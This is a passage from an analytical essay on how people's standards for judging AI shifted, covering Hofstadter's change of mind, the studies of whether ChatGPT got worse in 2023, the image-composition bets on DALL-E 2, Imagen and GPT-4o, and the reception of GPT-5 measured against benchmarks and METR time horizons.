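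The result doesn't extend to economics exams in general. Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester, had a reader put nine questions from his recent finals to GPT-4. It scored 4 out of 90, according to Landsburg's *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, after an older ChatGPT had scored zero. Two economists could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model in the same spring, each by the standard he used for his students. Someone who saw both posts might mistake the difference between the exams for a turn in opinion against GPT-4.

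Caplan could also have said that an A in his course was never worth much. His 2018 book *The Case Against Education* argues that most of what students learn has little to do with their later jobs. A commenter on the original bet had made nearly the same point, asking whether the AI's exam results would mean anything. Caplan instead kept the standard he had chosen in January and changed his forecast.

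### Hofstadter's change of mind

Douglas Hofstadter had given up his 1979 prediction about chess after Deep Blue. In June 2022 he wrote in the Economist, in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, that GPT-3 had a "mind-boggling hollowness" just beneath its surface. He and his colleague David Bender had asked it nonsense questions. GPT-3 answered that the world record for walking across the English Channel was 18 hours and 33 minutes, and that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless" because, in his view, GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

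Hofstadter's examples were weaker than they looked, because he had not told GPT-3 that some of the questions might be absurd. Other users found that it would often reject such questions if they included that warning in the prompt. Hofstadter thought that networks which could also see, hear and act might one day recognise absurd questions, and that a system conscious of itself was at least decades away. He asked readers not to hold him to that, since the world was changing faster than he had ever expected.

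A year later, he told the podcaster Amy Jo Kim that his "whole intellectual edifice" was collapsing. Kim gives the transcript in *Doug Hofstadter*. When he began thinking about minds and computers, around 1960, he believed a machine with anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. Now part of him thought machines would eclipse people in five years, and another part thought twenty. He said he found this terrifying and thought about it practically all the time.

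His argument started from what gives a symbol meaning. In the 1960s he had written a program that strung random words into grammatical sentences, and he had wondered why its words had no meaning when his own did. His answer, which he discussed at length in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, was that symbols have meaning when they reliably track things in the world. His program's words didn't, but he now thought the new chatbots' words mostly did. The chatbots still produced nonsense, such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3n+1 is odd (n = 1 gives 4), but less and less of it. He reasoned that if the words have meaning, there are ideas behind them, that ideas imply some thinking, and that thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said that nobody knew how far down it we were.

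Each step is open to question. A thermometer's reading reliably tracks the temperature, but few people would say that the thermometer has ideas. Hofstadter asked for more than that, a coherent match between many words and many things over a long time, but it is hard to say how much more would be enough for thinking. The case bears on moving goalposts because Hofstadter had published the test more than forty years earlier. The AI effect would have led him to drop it when machines seemed to be passing it, but he raised his opinion of the machines instead.

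Hofstadter's change of mind was less sudden than it seemed. Melanie Mitchell, his former student, opens her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence* with a 2014 meeting at Google where he told a room of engineers that he was terrified by AI's progress. In the interview he said the first systems that gave him pause dated from about twenty years earlier, and he named Deep Blue, Go programs and machine translation among the things that had undermined his beliefs. GPT-4 may have prompted him to say so plainly in public.

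In an Atlantic essay that appeared soon after the interview, Hofstadter reacted to a text that GPT-4 had written in his voice. He called systems such as GPT-4 "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were filling the world with fakery. *Hofstadter on LLMs* (Mill, 2023) quotes the passage. The Decoder (2023) quotes another part of his argument, that it is a deep mistake to treat systems with no experience outside text as reliable authorities about the world. Someone can consistently think that a machine writes badly today, can't be trusted, and will soon be cleverer than its users. The essay is harder to reconcile with what he had told Kim about meaning, that the chatbots' words were tracking the world quite well. He later wrote a sceptical letter to a reader who believed that a chatbot had become conscious, and Marcus published it in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*

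Caplan and Hofstadter are counterexamples to the claim that people always discount a milestone once a machine reaches it. Both had put a low opinion of AI in writing, and both raised it sharply within about a year. Their cases don't show how common such changes of mind are, because a famous sceptic who recants gets more attention than the many people who quietly changed their standards or never had any.

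### "Why is it so slow?"

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Altman said that the world had gone through a "two-week freak-out" over GPT-4 and that people were now asking, "Why is it so slow?" The alarm seems to have lasted longer than two weeks, since Hinton left Google seven weeks after GPT-4's release and Hofstadter's interview came later still. Altman's account fits the usual complaint about moving goalposts, but he did not say whether the people complaining in January were the ones who had been frightened in March 2023. A person could also think GPT-4 was extraordinary and still want faster answers from it.

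Two months later Altman criticised GPT-4 too. The podcaster Lex Fridman had been praising the model and asked him about its most impressive abilities. Altman replied, "I think it kind of sucks" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is over GPT-4*). Most headlines left out the rest of his answer, which Quartz reported. Altman said OpenAI's job was to live a few years in the future and remember that today's tools would look bad in hindsight.

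Altman was comparing GPT-4 with a model he expected to have, so his judgement could be true even if GPT-4 did everything that anyone had hoped for in 2022. He was also promoting the next model, and Quartz reports that he used the question to talk about how much more excited he was about GPT-5, or whatever it would be called. He had as much reason to talk GPT-4 down in March 2024 as he had to lower expectations before its launch, so neither remark is good evidence of how the public's standards were changing.

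### Was ChatGPT getting worse?

In the spring and summer of 2023, many users complained that ChatGPT had become worse since they started using it. Peter Welinder, a vice-president at OpenAI, answered in July that the company had not made GPT-4 "dumber" and that each new version was smarter than the last. He hypothesized that people who used a model more heavily started to notice faults they had missed before.

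Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested the models directly. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task:

- mathematics problems
- sensitive or dangerous questions
- opinion surveys
- questions that require several linked facts
- writing code
- US medical licensing questions
- visual puzzles

In the most quoted result, GPT-4 correctly told primes from composite numbers 84% of the time in March but only 51% in June. GPT-3.5 was much better at this task in June. GPT-4 also answered sensitive questions and opinion surveys less often in June, but it improved on questions that need several facts, while GPT-3.5 got worse at them. Both models made more formatting mistakes in code. Chen, Zaharia and Zou thought one common cause was that GPT-4 had become worse at following users' instructions.

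Random variation can't explain a drop of 33 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the same version, when asked again, gave a different answer only 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that much of this was a change in behaviour and not necessarily a loss of ability. The code test is the clearest case. The June version of GPT-4 tended to surround its code with marks that chat programs use to display code neatly. Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran the whole answer without removing the marks, so correct code could count as a failure. Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that the first version of the study tested the models only on prime numbers. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have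 scored zero, though neither could tell primes from composites.

The figures of 84% and 51% come from a later version of the study that tested both prime and composite numbers, which answers part of that objection. If half the numbers are prime, a model that gives the same answer every time scores 50%, so the June model did little or no better than that. GPT-4's accuracy on this task had fallen with this prompt, whether or not a different prompt would have produced better results.

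A separate project, *ChatLog* (Tu and colleagues, 2023), gave ChatGPT the same tests each month and also found scores moving in both directions. On questions about Wikipedia passages, its score on a measure of overlap with the correct answers fell from 58% in March to 48% in April. On recognising emotions in text, it rose from 25% in June to 29% in July and was back at 25% in September. Scores tended to hold steady between sudden changes, which Tu and colleagues suspected came from OpenAI updating the model.

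So at least some users had noticed a real change. A developer whose program ran GPT-4's code automatically could find that the new formatting had broken it overnight, and would be right to call the product worse. Welinder could be right about other users. Someone who asked for limericks in March and was relying on the model for their job by June had set it harder tasks and had more to lose from mistakes. They might have become dissatisfied even if the model had not changed.

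These studies don't show how much each cause contributed to the complaints, because they measured the models' answers but not the users' standards. To find out, someone would have had to ask the same people to rate the same answers in March and again in June, without saying which model had written them or when. Lower ratings in June would have meant that the users' standards had risen.

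## Multimodal models: images, sound and video

A child learns the word "cup" partly by seeing and holding cups. A language model trained only on text has processed the word millions of times, but only alongside other words. According to the grounding argument, such a model can't understand the word, however well it uses it. The psychologist Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem in 1990, compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

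The argument seemed to explain some of the mistakes of text-only models. In November 2022 José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, asked GPT-3 whether a suitcase one metre long, deep and wide would hold two boxes of the same length and depth but half the width. GPT-3 answered no, because the boxes had a total width of one metre.

Adding images was an obvious remedy if models lacked experience of the world, and some people treated it as a milestone early on. Prafulla Dhariwal, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the image generator DALL-E 2, told MIT Technology Review that models connecting vision and language were "a crucial step" towards machines that perceive the world as people do, and eventually towards AGI. Marcus quotes the remark in *Horse rides astronaut* and adds that Sam Altman was tweeting about AGI 45 minutes after announcing DALL-E 2.

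That announcement came in April 2022. GPT-4's image input, announced in March 2023, did not reach ChatGPT users until September. GPT-4o followed in May 2024 and could take in and produce speech directly, whereas the older voice feature had used separate models to turn speech into text and back. Most users got the new voice feature months later, and OpenAI didn't add GPT-4o's image generation to ChatGPT until March 2025. These delays matter for dating a change of opinion, because most people who dismissed GPT-4's vision in the summer of 2023 had seen only demonstrations of it.

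### Fourteen captions for DALL-E 2

Soon after the announcement, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, tried 14 captions they expected to be hard, with ten images for each. For five captions, at least one image showed everything they had asked for, but all ten images did so for none of the captions.

One caption described a red basketball with flowers on it, in front of a blue one with a similar pattern, and one image in ten was right. Another asked for an oil painting of a couple in evening dress, caught in heavy rain without umbrellas; five images were right, and the other five included an umbrella. A third described an old man talking to his parents, but none of the images showed two people older than him. For a caption about Supreme Court justices playing baseball against the FBI, any lettering in the images was gibberish.

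Marcus and colleagues also called the quality of the images "stunning", and noted that DALL-E 2 had correctly drawn a maple tree in January without leaves. They listed relations between objects, numbers and negation among its weaknesses. Before anyone was arguing about whether a later model had passed, they pointed out that the right measure of success depends on what the system is for. An artist who will choose one image from ten can judge the system by its best attempt, but a safety-critical system has to meet a much higher standard. The same roughly 140 pictures could therefore be scored as 5 out of 14 or as zero, depending on the standard.

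Part of the trouble was probably CLIP, a network that DALL-E 2 used to represent captions. OpenAI had trained CLIP to match captions with images, and one reader's comment on Marcus (2022) explained that treating a caption as an unordered bag of words is usually enough to do this. If a caption mentions an astronaut and a horse, the matching picture almost certainly has the astronaut on top, so learning who is riding whom does little to improve the matching.

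### The horse and the astronaut

OpenAI had publicised DALL-E 2 with pictures of an astronaut riding a horse. In May 2022 Google announced its own generator, Imagen, and claimed it had a deep level of language understanding. Marcus reversed OpenAI's prompt to a horse riding an astronaut. Google would not let him use Imagen, so he relied on examples that other people had published, including four attempts at the reversed prompt, all of which were wrong.

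Defenders of Imagen suggested that it might have learned that horses don't ride people, or that its training pictures might be at fault. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, found a more exact wording that produced a horse on an astronaut. Marcus argued that this ruled out those explanations, since Imagen could obviously draw the scene. He wrote that if a system produces a picture from one wording but fails with an equally sensible one, it is hard to say that it understands the second.

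This is a good argument about both the failure and the original success. A picture of an astronaut and a horse is most likely to show the astronaut riding the horse, so a system could produce it by guessing from the nouns. The reversed prompt, a horse riding an astronaut, distinguishes a system that guesses this way from one that uses the whole prompt. Failing it doesn't show that the difficulty was permanent, which was the question people were ready to bet on.

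### Alexander's bet

Scott Alexander had wanted a stained-glass picture and had got, among other things, a creature that was half woman and half raven. He wrote that he expected such problems to go away with a few months of research. A commenter called Vitor disagreed. Putting the right property on the right object required an internal model of the world, he thought, and truly solving the problem seemed to him "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI. In June 2022 they bet $100 on five prompts, which Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives in full:

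- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space who is holding a fox that wears lipstick
- as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

On 1 June 2025 they would give these prompts to the best image model available, which Alexander could choose, and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, on at least three prompts, at least one image was correct in every detail. If they disagreed, Gwern would judge.

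The rule was generous enough that a model could satisfy it while getting nine out of ten pictures wrong. If each picture independently has a one in ten chance of being right, the model will produce at least one correct picture in ten attempts for about 65% of prompts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and it will satisfy the rule about 77% of the time. Vitor had claimed that truly solving compositionality was as hard as human-level AI, but he accepted terms that required much less.

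Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, judging that Imagen had got three of the five prompts right: the cat, the llama and the basketball. Google did not let Imagen draw people, so he had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots. He counted one robot as a farmer partly because it wore a small hat. Google's other model, Parti, got two prompts right, and got a third only in its eleventh image, one past the limit.

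Many of his readers objected. Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, showed the pictures to ten of its raters. Nine approved the best cat picture. They split five to five on the llama, because some thought the object near its tail was a globe or was being held by the robot. None thought the farmer looked like a farmer. Surge AI concluded that only the cat clearly met the terms and that the bet should stay open, though it expected future models to succeed.

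In another test, 20 raters compared pictures from Imagen and DALL-E 2 blind. They preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two. Alexander had scored Imagen at three and DALL-E 2 at zero. A pass mark can make a small difference between models look large, particularly when the person marking has bet on the result.

Marcus (2022) replied to Alexander's early claim in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, comparing the episode to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in 1904 but was watching its trainer. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

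| Date | Model | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5, withdrawn |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5, unofficial |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement | 5 of 5 |

The January 2024 result annoyed people who had bet on it. Prediction market users had given a 62% chance of a win by the end of 2023, but when Surge AI tested DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, the better of the two still failed to put a bell on the llama's tail or a key in the raven's mouth. One user called the judge, Surge's Edwin Chen, an asshole, but Chen had not raised his standard. The terms had since 2022 required a picture to be correct in every detail.

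By the end of 2024 the dispute was mostly about small details. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, called Imagen 3's pictures fairly convincing but expressed concern that Chen might not find the basketball red enough. On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o got all five prompts right on the first try. Gwern accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander now thought the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had been "sort of blundering about" and succeeding partly by coincidence.

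Alexander moved the goalposts by making the bet easier for himself to win. He says that he and Vitor agreed to let robots stand in for people. But Vitor, when he conceded, complained that Alexander had shifted the terms and had announced, retracted and re-announced the result without consulting him. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander admitted that this was bad behaviour and apologised. His forecast was still a good one, because he had expected ordinary progress to fix the problem and it did so within the three years of the bet, though not within the few months he had first suggested.

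### What the win showed

Alexander's description of the bet became more ambitious after he won it. In 2022 he wrote that he did not want to claim that Imagen had "fully mastered compositionality". In 2025 he began by saying he had bet that AI would "master image compositionality", a phrase that does not appear in the bet's terms. He then argued that understanding is just pattern-matching at sufficient depth.

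In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but disputed the larger claim. He wrote that he had stayed out of the bet in 2022 because a company can train a model on any set of known prompts without giving it a general ability. He then asked GPT-4o for a picture of five characters standing on a stage in a fixed order, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

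GPT-4o's success on the five prompts probably did not come from training on them. Alexander replied that the model also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty, and Marcus had found one, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. The prompt from Marcus that GPT-4o failed was also new, but it was much harder than the ones in the bet, with more characters and with bodies that rarely appear in pictures. So the failure doesn't show whether GPT-4o had memorised the easier prompts or just made more mistakes as prompts grew longer. Alexander had already reported the latter. GPT-4o did not get everything right when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a set headline and a raven holding a key.

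In 2022, Ricón proposed a suitable test on Nintil, which was to take a task with simple rules, add more and more objects to it, and plot the success rate. If a system has learned the rules, its success rate should stay flat. On the handful of prompts that Alexander and Marcus tried, GPT-4o's success rate seems to fall as objects are added. Alexander thought that this resembled the limits of human working memory, and that a model able to draw one part at a time and check it against the prompt would do better. The comparison fits a person who hears a description once, but GPT-4o had access to the prompt throughout, as Alexander admitted. An illustrator who had the description in writing and enough time would get the bear's heads right.

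Marcus ended by predicting that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This is more precise than the bet he had offered on GPT-4, because he also reported finding half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour. If anyone repeated the search each year with the same rules, the time it took would be a rough measure of progress.

### Ricón's predictions for 2026

Ricón's November 2022 essay is useful because he was sceptical and gave dates for his predictions. He offered to bet up to $5,000 at even odds on each of several claims about what AI would not do by 2026, and put his chance of losing at less than 5%. His claims about images and video turned out as follows.

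He predicted that well-ordered lettering in images would be "a solved problem by 2026". In the pictures he had seen, most generators produced recognisable letters that didn't form sensible words, but Imagen could sometimes spell. His prediction was mostly right. In June 2025 Marcus tried Google's Imagen 4 and found it far better at text. But Marcus's *Image generation* also shows the model mislabelling the parts of a bicycle, so "solved" is too strong, at least for that date.

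He was sure that textures would improve, and they did. This was his easiest prediction, because a new version of Midjourney already produced better textures when he was writing. He expected video to become only "a bit" more consistent from one moment to the next, which is too vague to score.

He also expected image models to go on making absurd mistakes that any person could spot, and Marcus's examples show that they still did in the summer of 2025. He thought that larger models with the same architecture would keep failing to arrange objects as the prompt asked, and that robust composition would need training pictures with more complex scenes. GPT-4o's success doesn't refute this, because OpenAI built its image generation on a different design from DALL-E 2's. That difference also makes it harder to credit the success to size alone. Ricón had made a similar point about lettering, arguing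 against the slogan that scale is all you need and attributing Imagen's progress to careful work on how the prompt guides the picture.

His most quotable prediction was that AI would not generate a Hollywood-level film by 2026. To count, the film had to come from a prompt with only light editing, last at least an hour, appear in cinemas or on a large streaming site, and reach a stated score from critics or viewers. A prediction market gave this a 32% chance at the time.

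His reasoning was partly arithmetical. A two-hour film has 172,800 frames. If each frame is independently free of errors with probability 0.9999, a two-minute clip of 2,880 frames will be flawless about three times in four, but the whole film only about once in 32 million attempts. Ricón himself saw that assuming independence was a weakness. A model that keeps track of a bear will tend to draw it properly in every frame, and if it loses track, it will spoil many frames together.

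The film prediction probably held, at least if "by 2026" means before the year began. A film that met those conditions would have attracted wide attention, and none had by then. In March 2025 Ricón cancelled a companion bet that AI would not write complex software from a specification, because he thought it already could or soon would.

### Hands, clocks and handwriting

In 2022 and 2023 people often recognised AI pictures by their mangled hands and nonsense lettering. As these faults became rarer, critics pointed to others. The dates don't support calling every new complaint a moved goalpost.

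In April 2022, Marcus and colleagues demanded that models handle relations and numbers, and tested counting with a pear cut into seven pieces. Marcus repeated the demand in 2025 when he complained about a bear with two heads instead of three. Critics were also demanding reliability in 2022. In November of that year, before any video model was good enough to make people forget such flaws, Ricón complained that the eyes of a bear and the sails of a ship kept vanishing and reappearing in generated videos.

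Two of the old tests were repeated with Imagen 4. The first asks for a horse riding an astronaut. Imagen failed all four attempts in 2022, and Imagen 4 did the same when Marcus gave it the prompt in June 2025. The second, from a laboratory at Berkeley, asks for a stack of three blocks, each with its own shape and colour, with a green cube nearby. In 2022 Imagen left out the grey cube and replaced the blue cylinder with a blue cube. In 2025 Imagen 4 came close but still mixed up the objects' properties. Marcus also reported that OpenAI's o3 did better than Imagen 4 on some of his old examples. The newer results are from the middle of 2025, so they are a poor guide to the image models of 2026.

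The clock test does seem to be new. Marcus asked Imagen 4 for a woman writing with her left hand, with a watch on her right showing 3:20. The model put the watch on her left hand and got the time wrong. He says image models draw almost any time badly except 10:10, the time watches usually show in advertisements. His handwriting test for video is also from 2025. He asked Google's Veo for a close-up of a person writing a phrase into a planner, and the phrase was already on the page when the video began.

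A test can be fair even if it is introduced late. The clock test works for the same reason as the horse test. Most photographs of watches show the same time, so a model can produce a convincing watch without using the time in the prompt, and asking for any other time exposes this. Marcus was applying an old principle to a new object. He didn't claim that he had always regarded drawing clocks as the mark of intelligence, which would have been unfair.

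Researchers have been replacing image-recognition tests for much longer. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) starts with ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled images. In its yearly contest, programs sorted pictures into 1,000 classes and got credit if the right class was among their five best guesses. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut the error rate to 15.3%, 10.8 percentage points below the runner-up's. Scores kept improving until 2017.

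Programs with high ImageNet scores did badly on later tests that used distorted photographs and objects in unusual settings. They had often been recognising textures instead of shapes. Researchers therefore wrote tests with questions about how the objects in a picture relate to each other, or why a person in it looks surprised, and then tests such as MMMU that need expert knowledge. By the end of 2025, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj described models such as Gemini 3 Pro as rapidly saturating the reasoning tests too.

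They present this history as a series of attempts to disprove claims of machine intelligence. That seems right for ImageNet, because researchers had shown what the old test missed before they gave it up. But it is too generous to some of the later changes. Once the best models all score near the maximum on a test, researchers can no longer use it to rank them and need a harder one, even if nobody has found a flaw in the old one.

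### Did pictures settle the grounding argument?

According to the grounding argument, text alone isn't enough for understanding. The success of a model that also learns from pictures can't refute this, because the model doesn't learn from text alone. Its failures don't refute it either, since contact with the world could be necessary for understanding without being sufficient.

The change from DALL-E 2 to Imagen is more informative. DALL-E 2 used CLIP, which had learned from pictures paired with captions, while Imagen processed captions with a large language model trained only on text. According to the grounding argument, CLIP should have understood words better. A comment under *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do* says that the different text model was the main change, and that Google reported Imagen was better at composition, counting and spatial relations. If that is right, a model can learn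 a good deal from text about how objects are arranged, although another part of Imagen still had to learn from pictures what the objects look like. The evidence is modest, because Surge AI's raters saw little difference between the two systems on Alexander's prompts.

A direct test would compare two models with the same design and the same training text, but train one of them on pictures and video as well. Researchers would ask both models new written questions about suitcases, doorways and stacked blocks. If the argument is right, the model trained on pictures and video should do clearly better, and training the other model on more text should not eliminate the difference.

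A sceptic might still object that, because a computer represents a picture as a grid of numbers, a model that links words to pictures has only linked symbols to more symbols, and that real grounding requires a body that can act. Critics who asked for a body from the beginning are not moving the goalposts, but those who used to say that machines needed only to see should explain why seeing turned out not to be enough.

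## GPT-5: a release judged a disappointment

In the March 2024 interview in which he said GPT-4 "kind of sucks", Sam Altman also said he expected GPT-5 to differ from GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 did from GPT-3 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*). He didn't say how to measure the difference. Fortune (2024) reported the forecast on 19 March, more than 16 months before GPT-5 came out.

Later in the interview, Lex Fridman said that AI progress looked to him like a series of leaps. Altman replied that it felt continuous to him and that OpenAI did not want to shock the world. Although he had predicted a large jump earlier in the conversation, he said that if people still noticed leaps, perhaps OpenAI should release models in smaller steps and handle GPT-5 differently.

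OpenAI took smaller steps between GPT-4 and GPT-5. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article from launch day, lists GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 among the models released in between. Of these, o1 and o3 were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Many people had expected GPT-5 in 2024. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford repeats a rumour that OpenAI had at some point considered calling GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 "GPT-5", and he thinks o1 would have deserved the name most.

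In February 2025 Altman promised that GPT-5 would replace ChatGPT's menu of models with one system that "just works", and that free users would have unlimited access to it (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI could have kept that promise with a model no more capable than o3. But Altman also raised hopes about the new model's ability, saying that it scared him and was like having a PhD adviser on any topic. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a newsletter article written soon after the release, calls these claims overhyped.

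### The launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It included quick models, models that could reason at length, and a router that chose between them depending on the question. OpenAI made GPT-5 the only option in ChatGPT without warning users. The router failed immediately, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, and OpenAI gave paying users their old models back.

When a router fails, it can send a hard question to a quick model, and the user gets a poor answer under the name GPT-5. Users also couldn't easily tell which model had answered. Opinions from the first few days are therefore weak evidence of what the best version could do.

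Another reason many users were angry was that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o. Within days, more than 4,000 people had signed a petition to bring it back. Platformer reported a large backlash but judged GPT-5 clearly better than OpenAI's earlier models at coding, creative writing and other tasks. The petitioners were entitled to prefer a model that scored far lower on most tests, since a chatbot's manner matters to people who talk to it every day. But their complaint had nothing to do with how fast the technology was improving.

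Wildeford concluded from the test results that GPT-5 was a small step forward. It scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on a test of software repairs and did no better than xAI's Grok 4 on abstract puzzles. On his favourite test of research skill, its lead was within the margin of error. He thought GPT-5 would disappoint only people with unrealistic expectations, and that it mainly benefited ordinary users, who got a faster, simpler product that made fewer things up.

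The headlines were harsher. New Scientist said that GPT-5's modest gains suggested AI progress was slowing down, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". The newspaper quoted Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy, as saying it made sense for people to focus more on applications than on AGI, but left out his next sentence, in which he said the technology was still advancing very rapidly. According to Obsolete, the newspaper restored the sentence after he complained, without noting the change.

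Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" and that AGI was overhyped. Obsolete raised the concern that the verdict on GPT-5 was already affecting policy in Washington. Its evidence is mostly the order of events, so officials may have been citing GPT-5 to support views they already held.

### Marcus's and Newport's arguments

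Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". He told the Financial Times that GPT-5 had been the central icon of the attempt to reach AGI by scaling (training ever larger models on more data), and that it hadn't worked. He had predicted this for years, so he can't be accused of changing his standard after the release.

Marcus also told Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes for the New Yorker, that he didn't hear many companies saying 2025 models were much more useful to them than 2024 models, even though the newer ones did better on benchmarks. That is only an impression, but it had some support. Obsolete, which rejects the slowdown story, mentions an experiment by the research organisation METR which found that AI tools could slow programmers down while making them think they were being helped.

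Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, gave a technical explanation for the disappointment. He argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had been such large advances because OpenAI had made the models bigger and pre-trained them on more text, teaching them to predict it. At some point after GPT-4, companies found that this was bringing smaller gains, and from about autumn 2024 they turned to post-training, in which developers refine a pre-trained model to do better on particular kinds of task.

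He compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. In his analogy, GPT-3 was a sedan and GPT-4 a sports car, but the industry had stopped producing more powerful cars and was tuning the ones it had. He thought it could keep reporting better scores on specific benchmarks, but that its products would improve only incrementally, without the large leaps in practical ability that its leaders were predicting.

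Newport claimed that the gains now came from post-training and that such gains must be small, but the second claim does not follow from the first. Wildeford agreed with the first. He listed four ways to improve a model: more pre-training, more post-training on problems with checkable answers, more time to think about each question, and better tools. He compared pre-training to the spent first stage of a rocket whose other stages were still firing.

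GPT-5 was also a poor test of scaling. Wildeford estimated that the computing power for a model ten times the scale of GPT-4.5 would not exist until the end of 2025. GPT-5 answered so quickly that he suspected OpenAI had built it on something smaller than GPT-4.5. If so, its modest gain doesn't show that larger models fail to improve on smaller ones. But OpenAI may have avoided building on GPT-4.5 because the extra size wasn't worth the cost. That would partly support Marcus and Newport, since it would suggest that pre-training was running into trouble.

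### Comparing one generation with the next

Altman had promised a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and the obvious way to check is to compare the two jumps on the same tests. Alex Wilkins, the New Scientist reporter, told Obsolete that he had used two benchmarks, MMLU and HumanEval. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about many subjects, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, while GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, which tests the ability to write short pieces of code, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-5 scored 93.4%.

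Neither test could have shown a second jump of the same size. GPT-4 gained 42 points on MMLU, which left only 14 for any later model to gain. On HumanEval, GPT-5 gained fewer points than GPT-4 had, but it reduced the failure rate by a larger factor. GPT-4 cut failures to a third, from 100% to 33%, and GPT-5 cut them to a fifth, from 33% to 6.6%.

Epoch AI tried to avoid this problem by using different benchmarks for each jump. It picked tests that the AI community cited widely at the time, particularly those on which the earlier model had done badly, and measured the later model's gain in percentage points. It found dramatic improvements both times. The scores Obsolete collected are in line with this. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and GPT-5 solved 65%.

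Epoch's method helps explain why both releases could seem impressive, but it is weaker evidence of which jump was larger. Choosing tests that the old model failed and the new one was famous for passing will almost always produce a large gain. Epoch said it wanted to capture "perceived progress", called its approach naive, and warned that the comparison was subjective. It also pointed out that going from 90% to 95% may be harder than going from 50% to 55%, although both count as five points. Epoch had no scores for the original GPT-4 on three of the tests and used scores from later, mostly better versions, so it probably understated GPT-5's gain.

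METR's time horizon is a better basis for comparison because it has no ceiling at 100%. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. By Epoch's figures, GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The second increase was somewhat smaller but took less time, so by this measure progress hadn't slowed. The horizon doubled about 5.2 times in the 33 or 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4, or once every six and a half months. It then doubled about 4.6 times in the under 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or about once every six months.

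METR later revised its measurements. Its January 2026 table lists GPT-4's horizon as 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's as 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase. METR had originally estimated 137 minutes for GPT-5, and Epoch AI's regularly updated page, *GPT-5*, now shows 203. The model didn't change between these estimates, so the exact ratio doesn't deserve much weight, and 61 shouldn't be compared with the older figure of 36 for GPT-4.

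Wildeford had used the earlier trend to predict that GPT-5's horizon would be 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% chance that it would fall between 1.4 and 4.4 hours. METR's first estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes. The result was good evidence against a sudden slowdown. He thought it was also strong evidence against the idea, popular since OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, that the new kind of post-training would make progress extremely fast.

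### The effect of the baseline

GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 but seemed to be only a small advance. According to Obsolete, this was because people compared GPT-5 with the best models of the previous few months, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology.

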